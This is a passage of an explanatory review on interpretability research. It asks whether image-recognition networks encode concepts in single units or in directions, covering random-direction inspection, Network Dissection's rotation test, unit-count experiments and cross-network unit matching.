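# Evidence from vision networks (2013–2019) that concepts are encoded in directions rather than single units

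## Units, directions and the three claims at issue

An image-recognition network is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as breeds of dog or kinds of vehicle. In between, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers. It learns how to compute them from examples, and no engineer decides what any of them represents. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers disagreed about how these numbers encode a concept such as "dog" or "striped". One view was that a concept has its own number, which is high when the concept is in the picture and low otherwise. The other was that a concept corresponds to a weighted combination of many numbers, which can be represented geometrically as a direction in a space.

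### What a convolutional network computes

Most of the networks in the dispute were convolutional. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical one, trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a small grid of learned weights covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colour channels. The network slides each filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the pixels beneath the filter by the weights and adds up the products. This produces a grid of sums for each filter, with large values where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. The network then replaces negative sums with zero (the rectified linear function, or ReLU), keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood (max pooling) and normalises contrast across the filters.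 The result is 96 grids of 55 by 55 numbers.

The second layer does the same with those 96 grids in place of the colour channels, and three more convolutional layers follow, the last ending in 256 grids of 6 by 6. The network then processes all 9,216 numbers as one list, without regard to their spatial arrangement. It passes weighted sums of the list through two "fully connected" layers and converts the result into class probabilities. Training adjusts every weight, a little at a time, to bring these probabilities closer to the correct labels, which apply only to the final output.

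A *unit* is one coordinate of a layer's output. In a fully connected layer, it is a single number. In a convolutional layer, it is one filter with its whole grid of values, also called an activation map, a feature map or a channel. The *activation vector* is the list of all unit values in a layer for one input, or for one position in the image. For a convolutional layer, researchers can either take the values at one position or reduce each grid to one number. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014) kept the largest value in each grid, which reduced a layer with 256 filters and 36 positions to 256 numbers per image. The resulting vector records whether and how strongly each filter fired, but not where. Accuracy at naming what is in a picture fell slightly, from 43.2% to 41.5% on ImageNet, while the detection score,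 which also depends on locating objects, fell from 47.6 to 25.4.

### Scoring an image along a direction

An activation vector with n entries is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A *direction* is a vector of length 1 in that space, and an image's score along it is a weighted sum of the unit values. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write φ(x) for the activation vector of image x, so that the score along direction v is

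⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + … + vₙφₙ(x).

Suppose a layer has two units, and image A produces the values (4, 3) while image B produces (5, 0). The vector (0.8, 0.6) counts as a direction because it has length 1 (0.64 + 0.36 = 1). Along this direction, A scores 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 5 and B scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. Ranking the images by unit 1 alone reverses the order, with B at 5 and A at 4. Both activation vectors have length 5, so their scores along the direction differ only because A lies exactly along it and B lies at an angle to it. Someone who sorted a photo collection by unit 1 might well form a different idea of what the layer detects than someone who sorted it by the direction.

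Reading one unit is a special case of reading a direction. Unit 1 is the direction (1, 0), unit 2 is (0, 1), and unit i is the direction eᵢ, with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. These axes together form the *natural basis*. A rotation replaces them with another set of perpendicular axes. If the new axes in the example are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), image A becomes (5, 0) and image B becomes (4, −3). The rotation preserves lengths and distances, and reversing it recovers the original values, so the layer loses no information. Any linear classifier that worked before still works once its weights are rotated the same way.

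The rotation does change what each coordinate represents. A concept that was encoded by unit 1 alone now has weights (0.8, −0.6) on the two new coordinates. In a larger layer the mixing is more thorough. The squared weights of a direction add up to 1, so in a layer of 256 units a random direction has an average squared weight of 1/256 on each unit, and a typical weight of about 1/16 in size. A random rotation (a random orthogonal change of axes) therefore serves as a control. If the units are special, an observer should find the new axes less interpretable than the original ones.

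### Local and distributed codes

The terms for the two sides of the dispute are much older than the networks. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local when it uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Ten units that all fire for dogs and nothing else are therefore not a distributed representation, because each unit represents only dogs and can be interpreted by itself. In this report, a *local code* uses one unit for each concept, and a *distributed code* uses several units for each concept, with each unit also helping to represent other concepts.

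Some authors define these terms differently. *The Theory of Localist Representation and of a Purely Abstract Cognitive System* counts a unit as localist if one can interpret it without knowing the state of the others, so the ten dog units would qualify. Agrawal and colleagues call a code distributed when a group of features discriminates between classes but a single feature does not, which leaves open whether each feature also helps encode other concepts. Two papers that report a "distributed" code may therefore have measured different things.

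Hinton and colleagues favoured distributed codes because such codes generalise automatically between similar concepts. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns of activity over the same units, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will also change its predictions about gorillas. A network with one unit per animal needs an extra mechanism to do this.

### Why researchers looked at single units

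Part of the motive came from neuroscience. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, traces the phrase "grandmother cell" to a joke. In a 1969 lecture at MIT, the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin described a fictional surgeon who removed the brain cells that encoded a patient's mother and then moved on to studying grandmother cells. At about the same time, the Polish neurophysiologist Konorski seriously proposed "gnostic units" for complex objects. The idea had some support from findings that brain cells respond selectively, and that cells at later stages of visual processing respond to more specialised things. On Barwich's account, nobody ever disproved the idea because it stayed too vague. It was unclear even whether such a cell should respond to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. The review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*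 recounts that the best-known candidate in humans, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", responded to various pictures of the actress but also to a picture of her co-star Lisa Kudrow.

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues looked for the artificial counterpart. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos, then tested each neuron separately as a face detector on 37,000 images. The best neuron reached 81.7% accuracy, while answering "no face" every time would have given 64.8%. Picking the best of many neurons inflates the result somewhat, but the same search in an untrained copy of the network reached only 67.0%, so selection explains little of it. Another neuron, which became known as the "cat neuron", reached 74.8% on cat faces against the same 64.8% baseline.

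These neurons are real detectors, though far from perfect. Each location in the image had its own weights, so the network was not convolutional. Le and colleagues compared their neurons with simple filters and with other learning methods, but not with weighted sums of neurons from the same layer. Their result therefore shows that a unit can become selective for a concept nobody labelled, but not whether a weighted sum would have detected that concept better.

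Zeiler and Fergus's pictures did much to make single units seem natural objects of study. They took one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to produce an image of the pattern that caused it. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each feature map they displayed. Second-layer maps responded to corners and edges, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps included one for dog faces and another for birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps responded to whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs. The method builds in a focus on single units, because it zeroes the rest of the layer before making the image. But one of their examples suggests looking beyond single units. When they covered parts of a photograph with a grey square, they found that the strongest fifth-layer map responded to human faces, while the predicted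 class depended on the dog. They attributed this to the classifier using several maps at once.

Nine strong activations also show only a small part of a unit's behaviour. Agrawal and colleagues object that if a filter's top ten images are all cats, its response to the remaining cats is still unknown. They require a grandmother-cell filter for cats to fire strongly on all cats and on nothing else.

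### Why word vectors suggested directions

In research on language, the evidence already favored directions. A language network turns each word into a list of numbers, its word vector. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that a relation between words appears as a roughly constant difference between their vectors. For example, "apple" minus "apples" is close to "car" minus "cars". To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king − man + woman and looked for the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result, which was "queen". The method got almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions right, where guessing gets a small fraction of 1%. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, got higher scores with simpler models that had no nonlinear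 hidden layer. Their skip-gram model, which predicts the words around a given word, correctly answered 55% of questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar. The search skipped the words in the question, which makes the task easier.

In these simpler models, a word vector affects the predictions only through averages and weighted sums. Rotating all the word vectors and the output weights together leaves every prediction unchanged, so the training objective does not depend on the choice of axes. Szegedy and colleagues called the vectors "stable up to a rotation of the space" and concluded that their individual units were unlikely to carry meaning. They suspected something similar of vision networks.

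The parallel is suggestive but loose. A vision network applies the ReLU to each unit separately, so rotating the activations just before that step changes the output. Image B had the coordinates (4, −3) on the rotated axes, and a ReLU there would turn the −3 into zero, destroying information that the original axes preserve. Later authors say an architecture has a privileged basis when it treats its own axes differently from others in this way. Experiments are needed to determine whether training makes use of that basis.

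### The three claims

Discussions of how networks encode concepts often run together three claims that need separate evidence.

Claim 1: One can read a concept along some direction in a layer.

Claim 2: The unit axes are no better than other directions, or a concept spreads over several units.

Claim 3: A layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

Claim 1 is not trivial, because no direction and threshold can pick out a concept that is present exactly when one of two units is active and the other is not. But the claim is compatible with a local code, since a unit is itself a direction and a perfect grandmother cell would satisfy it. A linear classifier that detects dogs is evidence against a local code only if its weights, or a comparison with the best single unit, show that it needed several units. It must also work on new images, because in 256 dimensions a linear classifier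 can fit any yes-or-no labelling of 257 images in general position, even a meaningless one.

The first half of claim 2, that the choice of axes is arbitrary, is a considerably stronger claim than the second, that concepts spread over several units. Suppose that in a layer of 256 units the direction for "striped" has a weight of 0.5 on each of four units and zero on the others. The concept is spread over several units, but each of those four overlaps with the direction about eight times as much as a typical random direction does (0.5 against 1/16), so the unit axes are still far better places to look than arbitrary ones. Evidence that several units contribute to a concept therefore does not show that the choice of axes is arbitrary.

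Claim 3 concerns how many concepts there are. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so any further concept must overlap with others. Suppose that in the two-unit layer, unit 1 encodes "dog", unit 2 encodes "striped" and the direction (0.8, 0.6) encodes "grass". An image containing only grass, at strength 5, then produces (4, 3). A dog at strength 4 with stripes at strength 3 would produce the same values. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues pointed out that using perpendicular patterns prevents such interference but gives up the automatic generalisation they valued. Later authors use the term "superposition" for packing extra concepts along overlapping directions.

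If claim 3 is true, some concepts have no unit of their own, which supports the second half of claim 2. But claim 2 does not support claim 3. If 256 concepts have one unit each, a random rotation spreads every concept over practically all the units and makes the axes arbitrary, but there are still only 256 concepts on 256 perpendicular directions.

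## Are random directions as interpretable as units? Inspection and the rotation test

If the choice of axes in a layer is arbitrary, a random direction should be about as easy to interpret as a unit. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that the two were about equally interpretable. Their evidence was brief and consisted mostly of pictures, but researchers who set out to challenge the claim in 2017 still called it the default assumption.

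### Sorting images along a random direction

The usual way to interpret a unit was to look at the images that activate it most. For unit i, this means finding

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩,

the image with the largest score along the unit's own axis, together with the runners-up. Szegedy and colleagues then put a random vector v in the place of eᵢ,

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩,

and looked at the top images in the same way. They searched only held-out images, which the network had not seen in training, so it could not have memorised the images in the resulting rows.

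They did this with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, and with AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012. For MNIST they printed about ten top images for each of four units and four random directions. One unit's top images are 0s, 5s and 6s, and the caption describes the unit as sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom. Another unit's are almost all 2s. Among the random directions, one has almost all 5s, another has only 2s, and a third has a mixture of 2s and 3s. The AlexNet photographs also looked meaningful to them, both for units and for random directions. They concluded that the natural basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that "the space, rather than the individual units" contains the meaning.

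That is a broad conclusion to draw from so little evidence. The people who judged the rows knew which came from units and which from random directions, and they gave no scores. They do not say how many directions they looked at or how they chose the ones they printed. They also did not include rows of randomly picked images, which would have shown how often a viewer finds a theme in ten digits that have none. The captions suggest that finding a theme is fairly easy, because some offer two alternatives and so can fit many rows. One unit is captioned as responding to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one random direction to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

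Szegedy and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such rows leave the layer's behaviour on all other inputs unexplained.

### Why a random direction can have coherent top images

The coherent rows also have a simpler explanation, which does not require a random direction to encode anything. In its last layers, a network that classifies digits well gives similar activation vectors to images of the same digit, so the images form roughly ten clusters. Write μ for the centre of the cluster that contains image x. The image's score is then

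⟨φ(x), v⟩ = ⟨μ, v⟩ + ⟨φ(x) − μ, v⟩.

The first term is the same for every image of a digit, and the second depends on how the image differs from its cluster's centre. In a layer of n units, projecting onto a random direction shrinks any given distance by a factor of about √n (in root mean square), whether the distance is between two centres or from an image to its own centre. Clusters that are well separated in the layer therefore usually stay well separated along the direction.

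Suppose a layer has 256 units, the cluster centres lie 48 apart, and a typical image lies 8 from its own centre. Projecting onto a random direction divides both distances by about 16, so the centres end up about 3 apart, with a spread of 0.5 within each cluster. Among ten digits, the gap between the two highest-scoring centres will average a little over 1, which is more than twice the spread. With a gap of that size and about 1,000 images of each digit in the MNIST test set, the ten top-scoring images will almost certainly all show the same digit. If the top two centres score almost equally, those ten images will mix two digits.

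The random rows in the MNIST experiment fit this pattern, showing almost all 5s, all 2s, or 2s with 3s. Among the rows for units, one mixes 0s, 5s and 6s, and another mixes 5s, 6s and 9s. The digits in each of these two rows share a rounded stroke. A direction that merely ranked the clusters would seldom pick out three digits at once, so these units may well respond to the stroke itself. This is only weak evidence, because the experiment shows just four rows for units and four for random directions.

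Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, computed the average similarity among each direction's five top images, using an automatic measure of how alike two images look. They applied this to an early layer of ResNet50, a deep convolutional network, trained on small photographs in ten classes. Directions that pointed towards clusters of activation vectors had more similar top images than the layer's 256 units did. The same kind of gap appeared in untrained copies of the network, whose weights were still random, so top images can be coherent before a network has learned any concept. The automatic measure is only a rough substitute for a human viewer. In the layers where it worked best, it predicted people's choices with a score of up to 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. It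 was also checked only against human data on single units.

### Network Dissection

A better test has to cover more than the top few images and fix in advance what counts as a concept. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did both by comparing units with labelled pixels. They merged several existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept covers, but texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black patch on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat".

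The method treats each unit as an attempt to outline a concept. Bau and colleagues ran every Broden image through a network and collected the activation map of each unit k. They then found the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. After enlarging each map to the size of its image, they marked the pixels where the value reached the threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask for image x, written M_k(x). If L_c(x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the unit's score for that concept is the intersection over union,

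IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|,

where the bars count pixels. The sums run over all images that have at least one label of the same category as c. A perfect outline scores 1, and a mask that never touches the concept scores 0.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.04. Suppose a unit's masks cover 10,000 pixels in total, lamps also cover 10,000, and 800 pixels belong to both. The union is then 19,200 pixels and the IoU is 0.042, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though 92% of the pixels it marks are not part of a lamp. The threshold is lenient but still far above chance, since a mask that covers 0.5% of the pixels and is unrelated to the concept would score at most about 0.005.

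The fixed 0.5% also limits the maximum score. Every Broden pixel has one of eleven colour names, so the average colour covers about 9% of all pixels. A unit that marks 0.5% of them can reach an IoU of only about 0.055 for such a colour, even if every pixel it marks is correct. A score of 0.05 may therefore be excellent for "blue" but is poor for "lamp". The maximum is higher for small objects, and Bau and Zhou later found detectors for buses and aeroplanes that score above 0.25.

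A unit that passes the cut-off for several concepts counts as a detector only for the one it matches best. A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector, so ten lamp units add one to the score. Bau and colleagues call these unique detectors, and report that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

To see whether the labels made sense to people, they recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A rater saw 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and decided whether a word or phrase described most of them. Some phrases came from the method and others from people who had described the same units in an earlier study. According to *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended account of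 the work, they mixed the two kinds and did not tell raters which was which.

In the fifth and last convolutional layer (conv5) of a scene-trained AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. These figures cover only the 194 of 256 units for which people had found a valid description. Both rates were lower in the first layer, at 37% and 82%. In conv5, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for units that detect objects but only 39% for texture units, compared with 96% of the human descriptions of texture units. Raters judged only units, so the check does not show whether a low IoU makes a random direction hard for people to interpret.

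### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues used this score to decide between two explanations of why units are sometimes interpretable. The first is that most directions in a layer correspond to concepts, units included. A random rotation would then change which concepts appear on the axes but not how many. The second is that interpretable directions are unusual and training lines them up with the units, in which case a random rotation should reduce the number of detectors.

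Bau and colleagues tested this on conv5 of an AlexNet trained on 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories, such as kitchen and coast. They multiplied the layer's activation vector at each image position by a random orthogonal matrix Q, drawn so that every rotation was equally likely. This produced 256 new maps, each a weighted sum of all the original ones, which they scored in the same way as the original units. The rotated maps had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original units.

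Because a rotation can be reversed, it did not reduce the network's ability to classify images. Zhou and colleagues also tested whether a network could learn to use the rotated values without first reversing the rotation. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet, then retrained the top three layers from scratch on either the original or the rotated values. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original values and 51.7% with the rotated ones. The choice of axes therefore makes little difference to a linear read-out or a classifier stacked on the layer, but someone who interprets the axes one by one has a strong reason to prefer the original set.

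Bau and colleagues also rotated the axes gradually. They used fractional powers Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes in place, α = 1 applies the full rotation, and values in between rotate them part of the way along the shortest path. The number of unique detectors decreased as the rotation grew. This is what one would expect if concepts lie near the unit axes, because a small rotation leaves each new axis close to its original unit. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on scenes and on ImageNet. Interpretability dropped in both, so the result did not depend on a single random rotation or a single network. The drop was larger in the scene network, which had more detectors to begin with.

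A simple calculation suggests why the loss is so large. Suppose one unit detects lamps and has a value of 40 on a lamp, while the other 255 units have a root-mean-square value of 5 at the same position. Each unit has a typical weight of about 1/16 on a new axis, so the lamp unit contributes about 2.5. The other units' values form a vector of length 5 × √255, or about 80, so their contributions typically add up to about 5, positive or negative, which is about twice the lamp unit's contribution. On the original axes, the other units do not affect the lamp unit's value.

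Some of the rotated axes nevertheless look convincing. Zhou and colleagues compare the best single-unit detectors for five concepts with the best detectors of the same concepts after a random rotation. For most concepts, the unit has both better top images and a higher IoU. For "head", the rotated axis has top images that look highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole of Broden is lower. Someone who inspected only the top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, would have seen little wrong with it. Both groups' observations can therefore be correct, because a random direction can have coherent top images and still be a poor detector over the 0.5% of positions where it is strongest.

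The two groups may also have studied different kinds of layer. Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about a network's high layers, in particular the last layer of features before the output, while Bau and colleagues rotated a convolutional layer. Neither group ran its test on both kinds, so differences between layers may explain some of the disagreement.

### Units against the best mixtures

The rotation test rules out the strong form of claim 2 for this layer, at least for concepts in Broden, because those concepts are clearly easier to find along unit axes than along random ones. It is much weaker evidence that a concept has its own unit. Each rotated axis mixes nearly all the units in the layer, so the test compares units with typical mixtures, and the best mixture for a concept may be very different from a typical one.

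If the concept "striped" is again spread over four units with a weight of 0.5 on each, its direction overlaps with each of those units by 0.5 (the cosine of the angle between them). After a random rotation, the best of the 256 new axes will overlap with it by only about 0.18. If every concept in the layer were spread over four units in this way, none would have its own unit, yet the units would most likely still match concepts better than the rotated axes. An 80% fall could therefore occur with a local code or with one that spreads each concept over a handful of units. To distinguish the two, researchers have to find the best weights for each concept and compare the result with the best unit, as some later did with the same Broden labels.

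Bau and colleagues expected the inner layers to be partly nonlocal, and they noted earlier findings that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. They claimed that the natural basis is a meaningful decomposition and that the layer is partly "disentangled", meaning that some of its units match separate factors in the images. They described the result as consistent with training having converged to a special basis, not as proof of it.

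Klindt and colleagues examined the smallest possible mixtures, pairs of units. For every pair in their ResNet50 layer, they added the two units' standardised activations, computed the similarity of the resulting top images, and subtracted the score of the better unit. A large share of the differences were negative, which agrees with the rotation test, since mixing usually reduces interpretability. But for a good fraction of pairs, the top images were more similar for the sum than for either unit alone. The units that were already most interpretable had the least to gain. These results depend on the automatic similarity measure, which has limits, but they suggest that a layer can contain some units that are best read alone and others that are best read in combination.

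The scores also depend on which concepts Broden includes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching an understandable concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it. Their examples also show how the vocabulary shapes the labels. People described one fourth-layer unit as "windows" and another unit as "horizontal lines", while the method assigned them "chequered" and "crosswalk". *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) goes further, objecting that Network Dissection confuses alignment with a labelled concept with interpretability to people. But gaps in the vocabulary affect both units and random directions, so they would explain away the 80% fall only if random directions were especially good at detecting things that Broden leaves out. Nobody has shown that they are, although the test cannot rule it out.

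Because the test counts detectors, one whose IoU slips from 0.05 to 0.03 drops out of the total, so a moderate loss of alignment across many axes can produce a large fall in the count. The count also ignores duplicates, so if many axes in a rotated layer detect the same common concept, only one of them is counted. The 80% figure therefore should not be read as the share of a layer's interpretability that depends on its axes. The test also doesn't show which axes the network relies on to classify images, which requires removing units or directions and measuring how much classification worsens.

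### "Often", but less often than units

The best-known attempt to reconcile the two findings is a remark by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill. They worked with GoogLeNet, another image classifier, and mostly used synthetic images, which they made by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase a chosen unit's activation. The same procedure works for any direction. They cited both earlier results and reported that in their experience random directions "often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than basis directions".

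A synthetic image, built up from noise, shows what raises the score more directly than the top photographs from a dataset do. Those photographs can share a theme because a direction happens to rank one cluster first, and they can contain things that merely go along with whatever activates a unit. But the remark is an informed impression from people who had looked at a great many of these synthetic images. They report no rates and do not describe a count. They also note in the caption of their illustration that they picked its random directions by hand for being interpretable.

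The remark is compatible with the rotation test, although "often" is hard to compare with an IoU cut-off. A layer of 256 units can have at most 256 unique detectors, so at most 51 concepts can remain after an 80% fall. If each concept has one detector, that is a minority of the axes, but far more than none. How often a random direction "seems interpretable" depends heavily on whether the criterion is a theme in its top images or a match with labelled pixels across a dataset.

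Olah and colleagues did not take the higher rate for units as proof that units are the right objects to study. They showed one GoogLeNet unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Later authors call a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. Olah and colleagues also admitted that they had almost no idea how to select meaningful directions, or whether especially meaningful ones exist.

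### What human raters found

The missing experiment was a blind comparison in which people judge units and random directions without knowing which is which. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) came close with a language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers fed it about 625,000 sentences from four collections and, for each unit or random direction, took the ten highest-scoring sentences from one collection. Two annotators judged whether each set of ten had a pattern, such as a shared topic or sentence structure. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were the top-scoring ones or ten drawn at random.

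| What the ten sentences were | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Sentences drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were also about equally strong. When annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for units, 6.9 for random directions, and 5.1 for random sets. With so few sets, the study could have missed a moderate difference between units and random directions, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the one in the rotation test.

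The most telling result was that the pattern annotators saw in a unit's top sentences depended on where the sentences came from. For one unit, the top sentences from the question website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia text, the same unit's top sentences described dated historical events, and in novels they described people taking out documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie. Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is similar to the one for the rows of digits above. Similar sentences lie close together in BERT's space, and each collection occupies its own region. The top sentences in any direction therefore tend to lie near each other and be similar, whether or not the direction encodes what they share. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes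 that, in this setting, a convincing description does not distinguish a coordinate from a random direction.

This is stronger evidence against the 2013 method than for the 2013 conclusion. If top examples look equally coherent for units and for random directions, they are a poor way to tell whether the two differ. There is also less reason to expect special axes in BERT's final layer than in AlexNet's conv5, because BERT's final layer does not apply a ReLU to each unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less frequent across a whole dataset, so their result does not mean that directions in BERT encode nothing.

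Nobody seems to have run a blind rating of units against random directions in vision networks yet. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2025), Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's units with its principal components. These are perpendicular directions, each chosen to account for as much as possible of the variation in the activations that the earlier ones leave unexplained. For each unit or component, the 22 participants saw two sequences of images, one ordered by score and one shuffled, and had to pick the one with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with principal components than with units in every layer, with the largest differences in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

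Principal components are a rotation of the axes fitted to the data. Together with the 80% fall, the study suggests that units can be more interpretable than the directions in a typical rotation but less interpretable than those in a well-chosen one. The two results are not directly comparable, because Dey and colleagues tested whether people could see an order in the images, while Bau and colleagues tested for agreement with labelled concepts. Seeing an order is easier when a direction captures a lot of variation. The variation in the first fully connected layer is heavily concentrated in a few directions, where Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to account for 80% of it, compared with 2,782 units.

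Even a direct comparison with random directions would need careful controls. In a common rating task, participants see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then decide which of two new images also activates it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the unit. Guessing would give 50%, but participants got 60.0% right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently work out what a unit did not respond to and choose by elimination. When Colin and colleagues measured each network against its own baseline, the ranking of the two reversed. The baselines for units and random directions may well differ too, so both would have to be measured before anyone could say which are easier to understand.

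## How many units it takes to read a concept

The rotation test doesn't show whether a concept has its own unit or is spread over a handful. In 2014, three years before that test, Agrawal and colleagues counted the units needed for 20 kinds of object.

### Counting units class by class

The experiment used PASCAL, a collection of photographs with labelled boxes around people, animals, vehicles and household objects. An ImageNet-trained AlexNet processed the contents of each box, and the experiment recorded the largest value of each of the 256 units in the conv5 layer.

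Agrawal and colleagues first treated each unit alone as a detector. For a given class, they sorted the boxes by the unit's value and computed the unit's average precision. At any point in the sorted list, precision is the share of boxes so far that belong to the class, and recall is the share of the class's boxes found so far. Average precision is the mean precision over all levels of recall. It reaches 1 only if every box of the class ranks above every other box, so a grandmother cell for cats would score close to 1. They found units that resemble grandmother cells for bicycles, people, cars and cats, but for most classes, the precision of even the five best units fell steeply at modest recall.

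Next, they trained a linear read-out for each class on all 256 units and ranked the units by the size of their weights. They retrained the read-out on the top unit alone, then on the top 2, 3, 5, 10 and so on, and counted how many units it took to reach 50% and 90% of the average precision reached with all 256. The table gives their counts for about half of the classes.

| Class | Units for 50% of full performance | Units for 90% |
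|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 15 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 |
| TV monitor | 2 | 25 |
| Dog | 2 | 30 |
| Car | 3 | 30 |
| Bicycle | 3 | 35 |
| Aeroplane | 15 | 40 |
| Horse | 10 | 45 |
| Bird | 15 | 80 |
| Cow | 15 | 100 |
| Sofa | 25 | 100 |

"Person" comes closest to a local code. "Bicycle" looks similar at the 50% mark, but it needs 35 units to reach 90%, not far below the median of 40. Agrawal and colleagues write that most classes need around 30 to 40 units for 90%, but in their table nine of the 20 classes need 45 or more. They conclude that conv5 has a few units like grandmother cells and that most of its code is distributed.

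The counts are rough. They are upper limits, because ranking units by weight does not necessarily find the smallest sufficient set. If two units are near-duplicates, the read-out may split the weight between them, and both then rank lower. The steps between counts are also coarse at the top, so "80" means somewhere between 51 and 80. Finally, the 50% mark is easier to reach for common classes. A unit that orders the boxes at random has an average precision about equal to the class's share of the boxes. People are by far the most common class in PASCAL, so random ordering alone would achieve part of the 50% for "person".

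More seriously, Agrawal and colleagues did not repeat the count on rotated axes. If a direction has random weights on 256 axes, the 40 largest weights account for about 57% of the total squared weight. A read-out that kept only those 40 would still have a cosine of about 0.75 with the full one, even before retraining. Forty axes might therefore recover much of the full performance in any basis, so a count of 40 is poor evidence that the units are special. The small counts are harder to explain this way, because the two largest of 256 random weights account for only about 6% of the squared weight. Two units that reach half of full performance for "cat" probably have axes unusually close to the concept's direction.

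Agrawal and colleagues also compared the 50 top-ranked units of each class with those of every other class. They report little overlap, with more between related classes, and take this as a further sign of a distributed code. Two random sets of 50 units out of 256 would share 19.5% of their members on average. Under the definition Hinton and colleagues gave in 1986, a distributed code needs units that help represent several concepts, so little overlap is, if anything, evidence against one. But the comparison is a weak test either way, because with 20 classes, each listing 50 of the 256 units, the average unit is on about four lists whatever the code.

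The results differ in fc7, the last hidden layer, which has 4,096 units. Before any training on PASCAL, the read-outs needed between 8 and 40 units for 90% of full performance. After fine-tuning, which was further training on the 20 PASCAL classes, a single unit gave half of full performance for 18 of them. In conv5, fine-tuning reduced the counts only slightly for most classes, although "cow" fell from 100 units to 50. Training a network to output a class thus seems to concentrate that class in fewer units near the output. This is relevant to the 2013 claim by Szegedy and colleagues about this kind of layer but does not refute it, because the best of 4,096 random directions might also be a fair detector.

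### Units that reappear in other networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tested whether the axes matter without using concept labels. They trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet from different random starting weights, and all four reached accuracies between 58.6% and 58.9%. If the axes matter, the same units should appear in different networks, but if the choice of axes is arbitrary, each network would settle on its own axes, and a unit in one would correspond to a mixture of nearly all the units in another.

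They ran the ImageNet validation images through two of the networks and matched each unit in the first with the unit in the second whose activations correlated with it most strongly. Some pairs were almost identical. The share of units with no partner above a correlation of 0.5 was 17% in the first convolutional layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since it means one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance.

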